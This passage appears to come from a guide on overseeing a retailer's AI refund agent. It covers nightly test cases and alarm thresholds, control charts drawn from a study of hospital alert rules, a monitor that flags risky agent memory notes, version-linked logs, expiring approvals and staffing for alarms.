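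The retailer also needs to test the agent's decisions regularly. Suppose it runs 50 fixed refund cases every night, at a cost of five dollars, and the agent fails 1% of the time. At least one case would fail on about 40% of nights, so staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every failure. An alarm set for three or more failures in a night would go off by chance about five times a year. If the failure rate rose to 5%, that alarm would have a 46% chance of going off each night and an 84% chance of going off within three nights. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be about 8% each night, so the retailer would still need larger comparisons with the baseline to catch small increases.

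### Counting how often each rule fires

Live counts of alerts can reveal a rule that has stopped working. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of records for 226 alert rules at a hospital in Oregon. An expert looked at a chart of each rule's history and picked out 21 that seemed unusual. Further investigation confirmed that four were faults and eight were false alarms, while the other nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults before.

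The researchers also tried control charts, which flag counts that differ too much from the average. If a rule fires c̄ times a week on average, and the firings are independent, the usual limits are:

c̄ ± 3√c̄

If the refund agent transfers an average of 100 customers a week to a person, the chart's limits are 70 and 130. But if only four of those customers report an injury, the lower limit for injury transfers is −2, so the chart would never flag a week with none. For an event this rare, the retailer can set an alarm for two weeks in a row without one. At an average of four injury transfers a week, the probability that two given weeks both have none is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%.

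Control charts produced many false alarms in Oregon. The researchers could apply them to 154 of the 226 rules, and the charts flagged 62 of those. The expert considered only 18 of the 62 unusual, and most of those 18 were not confirmed as faults. But the charts flagged 18 of the 19 unusual rules among the 154, so they can reduce the number of histories that a person has to read.

Software can't count how often each of the refund agent's free-text instructions is triggered, but the retailer can count results such as transfers, refunds, refusals and payments after day 30. It should also record the reasons customers give, so that it can recognize when an event such as a courier strike has changed how customers use the agent.

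Software can also watch for risky notes in an agent's memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the notes an agent has retrieved and predicts, before the agent answers, whether they will cause an error. It caught 97% to 98% of the errors in two simulated workplaces. Judging from their published scores, about half of its warnings were false in one workplace and about 60% in the other. A false warning does little harm if the software only makes the agent answer without the suspect notes, but it could create considerable work if the software sends the conversation to a person.

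### Logs that connect an action to a version

Staff who find a bad refund need to know what the agent was using when it made the payment. Each payment record should therefore identify the running release, the documents and notes the agent retrieved, and any decision by the rule engine. Staff can then find every other refund made under the same instruction.

At an Oregon hospital, each edit to an alert rule overwrote the previous version, which made old faults harder to trace. One confirmed fault began in October 2010, on the day someone edited a rule about heart patients. The edit should have reduced alerts, but they at least doubled. Staff couldn't explain the increase or the later drop. Kassakian and colleagues point out that the record software could have saved each edit as a new version, but the hospital hadn't used that option.

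A log can fail too, as the one in Boston did. An engineer at the retailer could test its log once a quarter by making a harmless edit to a test copy of the agent, running a conversation, and asking a colleague to reconstruct the edit and the conversation from the log.

### Approvals that expire

An expiry date forces someone to look at an instruction again. At the Mayo Clinic, staff who propose a new alert have historically submitted a report on its value and effects within three months of launch. This follow-up is not an automatic expiry, and Al Wahsh and colleagues found that responsibility for an alert could still become unclear after launch.

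Automatic expiry can cause its own faults. Analysts in Oregon switched off a vaccination alert after each flu season and had to remember to switch it back on. They forgot in 2011–12 and 2014–15 because the analyst who normally did it was on leave both times. The retailer should therefore let an instruction expire automatically only if removing it makes the agent stricter. The courier-strike sentence can disappear on its expiry date. The injury rule should stay in force when its approval expires, and the software should remind the rule's owner and a deputy to review it.

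Renewals take time as well. If the retailer kept all two dozen edits from the first half of the year and approved each for 90 days, it would have to do about 100 renewals a year. Reviewing the whole prompt once a quarter would take four meetings a year, and reviewers would see how the instructions work together.

### Who responds to an alarm

Investigating failures is likely to cost more than running the tests. The nightly cases cost about $1,800 a year, but someone also has to read the failures, check recent changes and sometimes interview the people who made them. In Oregon, the researchers consulted analysts, pharmacists and clinical departments and still couldn't explain nine of the 21 unusual rules. They thought the causes would have been much easier to find soon after each change.

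Round-the-clock human monitoring, which xAI promised for Grok, is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees. The retailer could instead have software stop payments overnight when a serious alarm goes off, and have the support manager investigate in the morning. It should reserve automatic stops for alarms that rarely go off by chance.
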